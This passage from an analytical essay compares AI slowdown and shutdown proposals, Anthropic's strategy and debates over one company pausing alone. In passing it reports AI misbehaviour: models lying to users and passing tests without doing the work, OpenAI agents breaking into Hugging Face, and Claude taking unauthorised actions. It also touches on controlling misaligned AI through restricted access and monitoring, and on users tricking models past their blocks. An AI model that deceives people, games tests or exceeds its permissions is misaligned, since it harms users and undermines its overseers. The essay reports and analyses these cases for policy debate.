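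Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still trick models into giving answers their developers had tried to block. Models lied to users and passed tests without doing the task. Engineers can't fix such behaviour by correcting a faulty line of code, because training produces billions of numbers whose workings are mostly opaque. The break-in at Hugging Face is more recent evidence of such problems, though an optimist could reply that better containment would have prevented it.

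According to Scher and colleagues, who cite interviews from 2023 and 2025, Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%. If he expects people to make many wrong choices, this estimate is compatible with his claim that the right ones can make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

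AI might do much of the alignment research, which would shorten the time needed. Scher and colleagues call it irresponsible to count on this, because the first AIs able to help may be too weak to solve the problem or too misaligned to trust. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Soares thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But the AI Futures Project's preferred plan also relies on AI to do most of the alignment research. The main difference from Amodei's approach is that the AIs would have about a decade to do it, under close guard and with much less pressure to finish first.

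Nobody has a good way to estimate how many years the work will take. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might fall short, and they would prepare for one lasting decades. The AI Futures Project's "many years" and Amodei's hope for one or two are also judgements.

### Plan A: a verified slowdown

Plan A comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, well before either of Amodei's essays. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

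In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains how two governments that don't trust each other could keep such a deal. They would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They would then find the existing chips by tracing sales records and looking for data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of these chips. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could inspect what the other was doing.

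*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that auditors would need more than aggregate figures such as the overall size of a training run or the share of chips used for training. The equipment for closer monitoring doesn't exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop.

The agreement begins with a halt in training, which lasts about six months in the scenario and is the easiest stage to check. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, governments could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research with declarations of computing power and physical inspections, without seeing each other's algorithms. When training resumes, companies have to publish their algorithms, though not their weights, and the two countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the most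 gifted humans. They keep the AIs in guarded data centres and have them work on alignment. Alexander thinks today's alignment methods might still mostly work at that level, but the plan relies on the guards in case those methods fail.

China could hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, which is one reason the plan doesn't last longer. Another reason is that algorithms and chips keep improving, so a small laboratory might eventually be able to train a dangerous AI.

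*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors' suggestion that, as a precaution in the scenario, each country build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers before the other could take them. Kyle Corbitt, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on these terms.

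The precaution matters because the world would have far more computing power by then. Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that it would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and 10,000-fold in all by 2040. If the deal failed and the computers survived, an intelligence explosion could go much faster than it would have without a deal. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat, the monitoring works and the countries can be relied on to destroy the computers. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the project suggested that governments instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. The contributor thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

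Plan A's critics also include people who don't expect superintelligence soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong about the threat, but agrees that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose the plan, because it imposes heavy burdens to prevent something they don't expect.

A slowdown may sacrifice fewer benefits than Amodei's second premise implies. The authors expect economic output to roughly double every year during their slowdown, and Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. If they are right about how powerful AI will be, most of the benefits would still come. If AI is much less powerful, a slowdown would delay useful products and prevent little harm.

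### Plan S: a shutdown

Scher and colleagues' agreement is the most detailed version of Plan S. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many operations to train R1, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

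Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners used them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. A country that broke the rules would first face sanctions. If sanctions failed, other countries could act to disrupt its project.

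The agreement would also ban research aimed at superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually make the limits on training ineffective. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could match today's results with less than half a per cent of the computing power. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

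Supporters of the agreement admit that it would give up useful technology and America's lead, and create powers that a government could abuse. But they think an unrestrained race is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might have no rivals. They designed the agreement to stop development before AI could automate much of AI research. After that point, they say, governments would need to control how people run existing models, which requires more intrusive checks. AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, so those checks may be necessary now.

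The choice between Plans A and S depends largely on how long a treaty can last. *AI 2040* warns that a shutdown might collapse within a decade or so and restart the race in worse conditions. Arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about thirty years, but Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. If a collapse is likely, it's better to use the time to build somewhat stronger AI that can help with alignment. If the treaty is stable, or if stronger AI adds more danger than help, Plan S is better. *AI 2040* says Plan S might be better than the plan it proposes. Soares, who prefers Plan S, thinks an attempt at Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch.

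A commenter on the announcement argued for going further than either plan, because inspecting data centres would not help if researchers published an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict the knowledge to researchers with security clearance, which is almost the reverse of Plan A's publication rule. Another participant replied that if two governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it in secret, so the deal would become unstable when it mattered most.

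### Plan B: slowing down without a deal

The third plan, Plan B, has no treaty. Mowshowitz summarises it as fighting China by sabotaging its projects to gain time. Without agreed inspections, the United States would have to judge China's progress from its own intelligence, and it could slow down only as much as its lead allowed. IFP has recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation. Plan B would need these from the start.

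Like Plan B, Amodei's programme would slow AI development at home and restrict China's access to chips. But he doesn't propose sabotage, would not pause first, and doesn't treat chip controls as a last resort after failed talks.

| Plan | AI development | How governments would check compliance | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops briefly, then continues under a shared ceiling | Chip tracking, auditors in data centres, published algorithms | Until about 2040 in the scenario |
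| S | Large training runs and frontier research stop | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews with researchers | Potentially decades |
| B | Continues in the United States as slowly as the lead allows | No agreed checks; each country relies on intelligence | As long as the lead lasts |

### Whether China would agree

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why China might accept Plan A. China's leaders have similar worries about social disruption and loss of control, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. The second reason disappears if the United States loses its lead, which is a problem for Lifland's proposal to pause before negotiating. A short pause might convince China that the United States is serious, but if the talks were slow, the longer pause would let China catch up and give it less reason to sign.

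American companies might be an obstacle too. *AI 2040* predicts that the leading ones will strongly oppose the deal, since it would take away power they would otherwise gain.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. During a state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei applauded the channel in a footnote to his second essay. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent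 said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from after the talks included this agreement.

These steps are a long way from counting each other's chips or admitting inspectors, but they resemble the opening stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which countries build confidence and share information before they accept any limits. However, if the two governments agreed on Plan A in January 2027 and the monitoring equipment took one or two years to develop, it would not be ready until 2028 or 2029. Lifland forecasts that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. If so, the equipment would come too late unless the initial halt held in the meantime.

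## The charge that Anthropic races ahead in order to pause later

Until governments agree on a treaty, each frontier company decides for itself how fast to approach superintelligence and whether to stop before reaching it. Amodei says Anthropic tries to lead so that its rivals will copy its safety practices. CA23, the pseudonymous LessWrong author, thinks the company is really building a lead so that it can pause at the last moment.

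### The Race to the Top

Amodei argues that one company can reduce the risk from every company's models. If Anthropic publishes a safety technique, its rivals can use it. If talented people join because of a responsible practice, other employers have a reason to match it. Detailed public analyses of the risks should also help society oversee the whole industry. By Amodei's standard, Anthropic succeeds if the total risk from AI is lower than it would have been without the company.

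His most specific example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If three researchers in a row tell a rival that they preferred Anthropic because it admits outside evaluators, the rival's recruiters will want evaluators too, whatever its managers think about the risks of AI. Amodei has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

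Market pressure should work best for practices that recruits can see and that rivals can copy without falling behind. A rival can pay for evaluators and still keep pace, but it could lose its place in the race if it copied a six-week training delay. Few researchers choose an employer because it trains its models late. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the measures that slow a company down, which are the ones Amodei now wants the law to require.

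Amodei admits to "a real tension", because a company in the lead has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. He says Anthropic has struggled with this tension for six years and made many mistakes, but has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

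He denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". That approach would succeed only if Anthropic finished first. In a Race to the Top, Anthropic could finish second and still succeed, provided the winner had adopted good enough practices.

### Running two races at once

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running both races, so its rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate. He also uses Amodei's footnote against him, arguing that if a company can run the Race to the Top from second place, or from joint first, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward.

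Amodei asks whether the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, while Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic should be first or a close second. Taking the lead gives Anthropic some additional influence over rivals but also speeds up AI development somewhat, and Amodei doesn't estimate either effect. Dropping back might slow development less than Mowshowitz hopes, though, because a leader with a competitor a few weeks behind also has good reason to hurry.

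A month before the essay, Mowshowitz made a more general version of the argument in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that a company can be the best available option and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes its methods can solve the problem, but that anyone who thinks the problem goes well beyond those methods should expect things to go badly whichever company leads.

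Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the recruiting story. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices affected their decision. If they repeat this praise to a rival, the rival will overestimate how much recruits care about safety. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. But the effect could fade if rivals realized they were losing candidates over pay or the quality of the research.

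### How staying ahead becomes a duty

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, has described how the wish to do good can push a company to go faster. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that one reason for leaving about three months earlier was no longer being confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. Zarkesh published the letter on 26 November, before Amodei's essay, and updated it on 1 December.

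Zarkesh's letter describes Anthropic's founding premise as sincere and Amodei as driven by an immense care for the world, and it doesn't accuse the company of hypocrisy. The problem begins with the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If that is true, there is a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and any safety measure that might make it lose the lead seems to create a safety risk of its own. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case for such a measure had to be before the company would take it.

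This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because a company that follows it can justify relaxing a safety rule whenever it expects a competitor's rule to be even laxer. It also makes commercial and moral motives hard to tell apart, even for the people who have them, because both are reasons to stay ahead.

Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. According to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, Zarkesh says the company likewise went from seeing recursive self-improvement as acceptable to seeing it as worth pursuing.

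Zarkesh also worries that competition from Anthropic may have led OpenAI and Google to concentrate more on self-improvement, and that Chinese companies may have progressed faster through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). According to DoNews, Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's hard line towards its competitors and China hinders the cooperation that would let everyone slow down.

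The Race to the Top needs some of that cooperation. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's argument that Anthropic's example may have little effect on companies that don't trust it or share its standards. One example is OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining loss. Zarkesh suggests that people at Anthropic would be quick to see this as a competitive tactic, because if OpenAI were sincere about safety, they would have to ask whether staying ahead of OpenAI did any good. Anthropic's public response was better than this suggests, since Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve.

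DoNews says Zarkesh accepts that the embedded evaluators and the training delay are real investments in safety. So the charge is that Anthropic requires very strong reasons before it takes costly precautions, not that it takes none.

### The strategy CA23 describes

CA23 makes a more specific accusation, calling the alleged plan Anthropic's "revealed strategy". The phrase comes from the economists' idea of revealed preference, in which a person's choices are a better guide to what they want than their words. The strategy has three steps:

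1. Anthropic races as fast as possible to the most capable AI it thinks it can control.
2. It pauses there and burns its lead, spending the time before its rivals catch up on alignment research instead of further capability.
3. It finishes the intelligence explosion and gambles on a pivotal act, one decisive action, taken with powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI.

Controlling an AI, in this sense, means preventing it from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, mainly by restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A more capable AI is a better researcher but harder to control. The plan is to stop increasing capability when the AI is as useful as it can be while people can still control it.

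Stopping earlier would be safer, but each week of the pause would achieve less. Alexander defends using a lead this way if a global pause fails. He says a company should wait until the last moment because very advanced AIs can then help with alignment research.

The third step is there because the pause cannot last. If Anthropic aligned its AI and then simply sold it to customers, a less careful company might build a misaligned superintelligence a few weeks later, and the danger would return. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a LessWrong post from 2025, argues that reaching powerful AI first matters only if the winner uses it to stop others from building reckless or power-seeking AI, since any material benefits would otherwise be short-lived.

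The term "pivotal act" covers plans with very different political consequences. Some are adversarial, and the company would act alone. Anthropic might, for instance, disable competitors' projects without asking anyone. Others are cooperative and involve a group of companies and countries, or most of the world. For example, Anthropic might use its AI to help governments design inspections that every country could accept. People who would welcome this cooperative plan could be horrified by the adversarial one.

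Amodei's stated strategy, the Race to the Top, and the one CA23 describes both require Anthropic to be at or near the frontier, so its position there doesn't show which one it is following. In the Race to the Top, the lead gives Anthropic influence it can use all the time, whereas in the alleged strategy, Anthropic builds up a lead to use once, for a pause. A company with that plan would be reluctant to slow down early, since each week of lead it gave up would shorten the pause.

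### What CA23 grants in Anthropic's favour

CA23 calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but begins with six points in its defence. The first is that lasting safety from human extinction is very hard to achieve, and that the strategy is one of very few plans anyone has laid out in full. Since July, the AI Futures Project has offered others in Plans A and S, but those require the United States and China to agree. A company can carry out most of CA23's version by itself, which makes it easier to attempt but no safer.

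The second depends on how large the risk of misalignment is. If it is negligible, the strategy might be the best available. The main question about superintelligence would then be who controlled it, and a company that trusted its own intentions would want to get there first. But Anthropic's leaders say they take misalignment seriously, and planning to pause later makes little sense unless they do.

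CA23 then suggests that people today are not very moral, and that this plausibly motivates Anthropic to accumulate power. If existing governments and companies would use superintelligence badly, it could be better for a group with higher standards to have it. But nearly any group seeking power can believe that its own standards are higher, which weakens this defence. Outsiders would also need some way to check that Anthropic's standards were higher, and to correct the company if they slipped.

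The fourth point is that Anthropic's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's. Prosaic misalignment is the ordinary kind found in current models, such as a model claiming to have finished a task that it skipped. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence for CA23's view. But Anthropic also paused some training this year after Claude took unauthorised actions, and each new model can change the ranking. Even a clear advantage in everyday behaviour would not show that the company's methods will work on a superintelligence.

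The last two points concern influence. CA23 says commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably led some competitors to make safety improvements they would not otherwise have made. Amodei was among the executives who signed the White House Accord, which is an example of the first point, but Anthropic's size also lets David Sacks dismiss its requests as regulatory capture. On the second point, the accord's request to companies for independent outside checks came less than three weeks after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The timing is consistent with his theory, but the break-in had already given every company its own reason to want outside checks.

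These two points support the Race to the Top at least as well as they support the plan CA23 describes. Someone could accept both and still think Anthropic should use its money and influence to slow the industry down now.

### A lead of less than a month

CA23's first objection is to the second step. CA23 argues that, on present evidence, Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use up. That is far shorter than the two- and six-month leads in Alexander's examples, and shorter than the "few months" that Amodei gives as the usual maximum gap between the top American companies.

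How long Anthropic could pause depends on which rival it is trying to stay ahead of. If OpenAI refused to pause, Anthropic could pause only until OpenAI caught up. If OpenAI and the other leading American companies also paused, they could all wait until the nearest company outside the agreement caught up. China is about three months behind, so an agreement among the American companies might triple the time available. A company that expects to use up its lead by pausing therefore has a reason to cultivate good relations with its rivals, which Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has failed to do.

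Racing ahead also tends to use up the lead that Anthropic would need in order to pause. To pay for the race, Anthropic has to sell its best models, and competitors can study them or train on their outputs. Competitors can also learn from its success which approaches are worth trying. Spies have more reason to steal from the leading company than from any other. Anthropic could keep its newest model to itself for longer, but it would lose revenue it needs for chips.

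A short lead might still be enough if AI did the research very quickly. Suppose that Anthropic has a lead of one month and AI makes alignment research ten times as fast. It could then do ten months' worth of research at the ordinary speed before its nearest rival caught up. Whether that would be enough depends on how much work alignment needs:

| Alignment work still needed, at ordinary speed | Lead needed if AI makes it 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast |
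|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months | 1.2 months | 12 days |
| 2 years | 8 months | 2.4 months | 24 days |
| 5 years | 20 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 10 years | 40 months | 12 months | 4 months |

At ten times the ordinary speed, a one-month lead falls slightly short of the low end of Amodei's "extra year or two". At thirty times, it would cover the full two years. If the AI Futures Project is right that the work will take many years, a month would be too little at any speed in the table.

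### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that Anthropic can spend the whole month on alignment. But if it did, its rival would have caught up by the end of the month, and Anthropic would still have to finish the intelligence explosion and carry out a pivotal act before the rival did something dangerous. If Anthropic reserved ten days for this, the remaining 20 would give it 200 days' worth of alignment research, or about six and a half months.

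The meaning of "one month ahead" also matters. If the rival follows the same path as Anthropic exactly a month later, Anthropic has a month. But the rival may instead be behind by the amount of research it could do in a month at today's speed. Its own AI will be only slightly weaker than Anthropic's and might also make it about ten times as fast, in which case it would catch up in about three days. Anthropic, also working ten times as fast, would do a month's worth of work at today's speed in those three days, so the acceleration would have gained it nothing.

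The tenfold figure is uncertain too. AI can multiply research labour, but experiments also need computing power. Under the formula Tadepalli used for AI research in general, ten times the labour with the same computing power makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. But during a pause, Anthropic could give its alignment researchers the chips it normally uses for capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, this would raise the share of chips for safety and other research from 4% to 68%, a 17-fold increase. If all of that share went to alignment, progress with ten times the labour would be nearly 13 times as fast under the same formula. This estimate ignores the chips needed to run the AI researchers, and the formula may not fit alignment research, but it suggests that moving the chips could matter as much as having better AI.

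People would also have to check the AI's research on how to align the next AI, because the plan has Anthropic pause before it knows that its current one is aligned. If the AI did ten months' worth of research in a month but the staff could properly review only three months' worth, the company could rely only on the part they had reviewed. The rest might contain mistakes that nobody had found. Good tools for checking would help, and Anthropic could build them before the pause.

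Ten months of work would be enough only if the problem were small enough to solve in that time and the AI's help were honest or at least easy to check. Anthropic would also have to stop when the AI it was relying on was strong enough to provide the tenfold speed but still under its control.

Anthropic would face its hardest choice if the month ended and the safety work had failed. It could continue with an AI it didn't trust, or stay paused and let its rival overtake it. The reasoning Zarkesh describes would push it to continue, because it would believe the rival was more dangerous. Anthropic can extend its present training delay if the safety work isn't finished, but when a company pauses by using up its lead, its competitors' progress determines how much time it has.

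### Whether the strategy is shown or inferred

Direct testimony supports the first step. Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press than in private, where they express fear. Zarkesh's account of a strategy that gradually came to favour pushing the frontier is consistent with Coxon's.

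Racing has other possible explanations, though. A company might race because it needs revenue or because its investors expect growth. It might also sincerely believe in the Race to the Top and think that the extra influence it gains by being first is worth the acceleration. Former employees can describe the speed and mood inside a company more reliably than they can say which of these motives matters most to its leaders.

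The other two steps are in the future. Anthropic has not yet reached the most capable AI it can control, so it has not had to choose whether to pause there, and it has never been in a position to attempt a pivotal act. Its conduct cannot have revealed these choices, so CA23 has to infer them, presumably from what would make sense of the racing, since a company that fears superintelligence and builds it anyway ought to have some plan for the dangerous part. That is a reasonable guess, but the company's leaders may disagree among themselves or may not have decided. The 2025 LessWrong post was more cautious and admitted not knowing how Amodei thought about using powerful AI to end the danger.

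The training delay, which Amodei disclosed the day after CA23's post, fits poorly with CA23's account. If Anthropic's lead is less than a month, a delay of at least six weeks could have used up all of it, even allowing for the time that smaller-scale research will recover. A company racing "as fast as possible" would not normally do that. If the lead is long enough to outlast the delay, the charge of racing is easier to maintain, but the objection that there will be hardly any lead to use up is weaker.

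CA23 could reply that the delay helped Anthropic in the race. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights, and Anthropic would lose its lead if they were stolen. OpenAI had also paused the training of its most capable models in September, so Anthropic would lose less ground by waiting. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and that at other times circumstances force it to act in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Outsiders can't yet tell which of these happened in November.

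Amodei's proposals to Congress are also evidence against the third step. An agency that could stop training runs and lengthen the waiting period would end Anthropic's freedom to finish an intelligence explosion whenever it chose, so a company that planned to do this would have reason to oppose such an agency. But Anthropic risks little by asking for a law as long as the law is unlikely to pass, and a short waiting period that applied to everyone might leave it in the same place relative to its rivals. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic lobbied for a long waiting period, or accepted an agency with the power to stop it at a bad time for the company.

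Anthropic's internal documents would be the most useful evidence. If the company plans to burn its lead, it should at some point write down the level of capability at which it will stop, and work out how many chips and researchers will then move to alignment. It would also need some idea of what to do when the pause ends and whether governments would have a say. Embedded evaluators could look for such plans. Finding none would not prove that Anthropic was following the Race to the Top, because it might have no plan for that stage.

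Outsiders can watch what Anthropic does when a precaution would mean losing its lead. In January, the company has to decide whether its alignment and security are good enough to start the postponed training run. If it extended the delay even though a rival had just released a better model, it would be hard to keep believing that it was racing as fast as it could. If it starts on schedule, the decision will be consistent with either account.

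## Whether one company should stop without the others

A company that saves its lead for a late pause has to keep racing until then. It could instead stop now, while its rivals are still training, and hope they follow. People in the industry have mostly treated this as a mistake. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), July's open letter from employees, said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic had warned in June that a company slowing down alone could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed a training run anyway.

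Alexander, Irving and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already spent that month arguing about whether one company should stop without the others. None of them knew about the delay when he wrote his post.

### Alexander's case against SURA

Alexander sorts plans for surviving superintelligence into two families. What he calls Plan A is any global pause, so it includes both the verified slowdown and the shutdown described in *AI 2040*. Plan C is his name for everything else. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it in four steps:

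1. The companies that take misalignment seriously race to widen their lead over the ones that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. By then there may be only one such company.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

This is close to the strategy CA23 attributes to Anthropic. Alexander recommends it only as a backup.

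Scott Alexander argues against SURA, the belief that the only ethical course is to stop and raise the alarm, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the three demands Alexander thinks SURA makes of people who take misalignment seriously. Their companies must stop, whether or not they expect the race to go on without them. Employees must resign, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. A country that came to share their view should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expected China to continue.

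Alexander objects that these demands would ruin the backup plan. If the careful companies stop and the careful employees leave, the people still building superintelligence will be the ones who worry about it least, and they are unlikely to pause at the end. Because he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, he believes much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on the backup plan. He therefore wants companies that take the danger seriously to stay in the race and prepare to pause together, and he doesn't think their employees have a duty to quit. He also argues that SURA makes even a global pause less likely.

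Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of ending well if it does. If it doesn't, the backup plan has a 50% chance of ending well. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 54%, and 45 of those 54 points come from the backup plan. If the careful companies stopped, they might raise the chance of a global pause to 15% but cut the backup plan's chance to 40%, which would lower the overall chance to 47.5%.

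But if the backup plan had only a 10% chance to begin with, and stopping cut it by the same proportion, to 8%, the overall chance would rise from 18% to about 20%. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in a race has little to lose by stopping.

Alexander recognises this. He says SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is very unlikely to succeed, at least under the backup plan; that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that the list is incomplete, so SURA could be right even if all four beliefs were false. He says Alexander's best point is that a global pause would likely fail, and he is very unsure how hard alignment would be under the backup plan.

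Mowshowitz agrees that the backup plan would suffer if everyone obeyed SURA completely, but his main reply is that one more resignation is much less clearly harmful. A researcher who leaves and explains why takes a little skill away from the company, but may also make the people who stay more cautious. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans on balance, though he isn't certain. He also points out that the world can need work on both plans without each person having to do both.

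He is more confident than Alexander that resignations raise the alarm. They can attract attention, and Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues at Anthropic got coverage as far away as China. It is harder to tell whether such letters bring a pause any closer.

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) supports Alexander with an economic argument. Monitoring a model during training costs money, and waiting when something looks risky takes time. A company can do both if it has a lead and little competition. If the leading companies paused, the others would catch up, and every company would then take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this did not affect the views in it.

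Decker also believes that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. On that view, a lead will be more useful later, when there is more danger to address. But this is mainly an argument against a long stop, because a leader that stops briefly keeps most of its lead.

### Irving's conditional pause

Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a strawman, and says Alexander admits this deep into the post. Alexander made a similar complaint about other people in his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter of a pause keeps explaining that China would stop training too, and an opponent keeps objecting as if America would stop alone.

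The version Irving defends starts with a frontier company saying that it has stopped its capabilities research. This could mean stopping all its frontier training runs, or its smaller experiments as well. The company moves the researchers to alignment or to its products instead of firing them. If other companies don't follow, it starts training again.

A company that pauses alone also decides what the pause covers. Irving thinks this makes it much easier than a pause that many companies have to agree on, because managers can define it by existing teams and projects. A company could tell its pretraining team to stop without first settling with Google what counts as capabilities research. It would say that it wants to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time and fit it better with what they are doing. Acting alone also avoids some of the legal difficulties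 that Amodei sees in coordination between competitors.

This answers much of Alexander's objection. The careful company keeps its staff and income, and if nobody follows, it returns to the race with a smaller lead. Lifland's proposal that the United States pause before it negotiates with China applies the same idea to a country.

A company could keep training and promise to stop as soon as its rivals do, so that it never risks its lead. Alexander thinks it must be easier to get a company to do this than to actually stop. Irving disagrees, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies seldom do.

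One problem with conditional promises to stop is that they may change nothing. If OpenAI will stop when Anthropic stops, and Anthropic will stop when OpenAI stops, both can keep training forever without breaking their word. One of them has to stop first, or they have to agree on a date.

It can also be unclear whether a rival has stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

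Suppose Anthropic had promised beforehand to stop if OpenAI did. OpenAI had slowed a release, which is different from stopping a training run. It was also rewriting the framework that defined "critical", so nobody could be sure what would end the slowdown. A manager at Anthropic who wanted to keep training could have argued in good faith that the condition had not been met.

Irving's own pause only partly avoids this problem. When deciding whether to resume, the company will again have only ambiguous evidence of whether its rivals have followed. But it will already have stopped, which gives its rivals something definite to respond to. If the evidence is unclear, a company that has only made a promise will probably keep training, while one that has paused might wait a little longer. Commercial pressure would still push the paused company to conclude that nobody had followed.

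### A one-month stop by a company three months ahead

A simple example shows what the company risks by stopping. It is three months ahead of its only serious rival, so the rival will reach the company's present level in three months. Both improve at the same steady speed, and a company that stops makes no progress. The leading company stops on 1 March.

| What happens | The company's lead afterwards | How much later anyone reaches the next dangerous level |
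|---|---|---|
| The rival joins at once, and both resume after a month | 3 months | 1 month |
| The rival joins after two weeks, and both resume on 1 April | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| The rival doesn't join, and the company resumes on 1 April | 2 months | 1 month |
| The rival doesn't join, and the company never resumes | None by 1 June; the rival then leads | 3 months |

If the rival joins, the result depends on whether both companies stop the same kind of work and resume at the same time. A rival that continued its smaller experiments would gain some ground, and one that resumed a week early would gain a week.

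In the example, the company loses a month of lead if the rival doesn't join, because the rival is assumed to advance just as fast without the company's new products. But rivals often learn from the leader's products. If a month without new ones slowed the rival to half speed, the company would lose only two weeks. The size of the lead matters more. CA23 expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead, and a company three weeks ahead would finish a one-month stop about a week behind a rival that didn't slow down.

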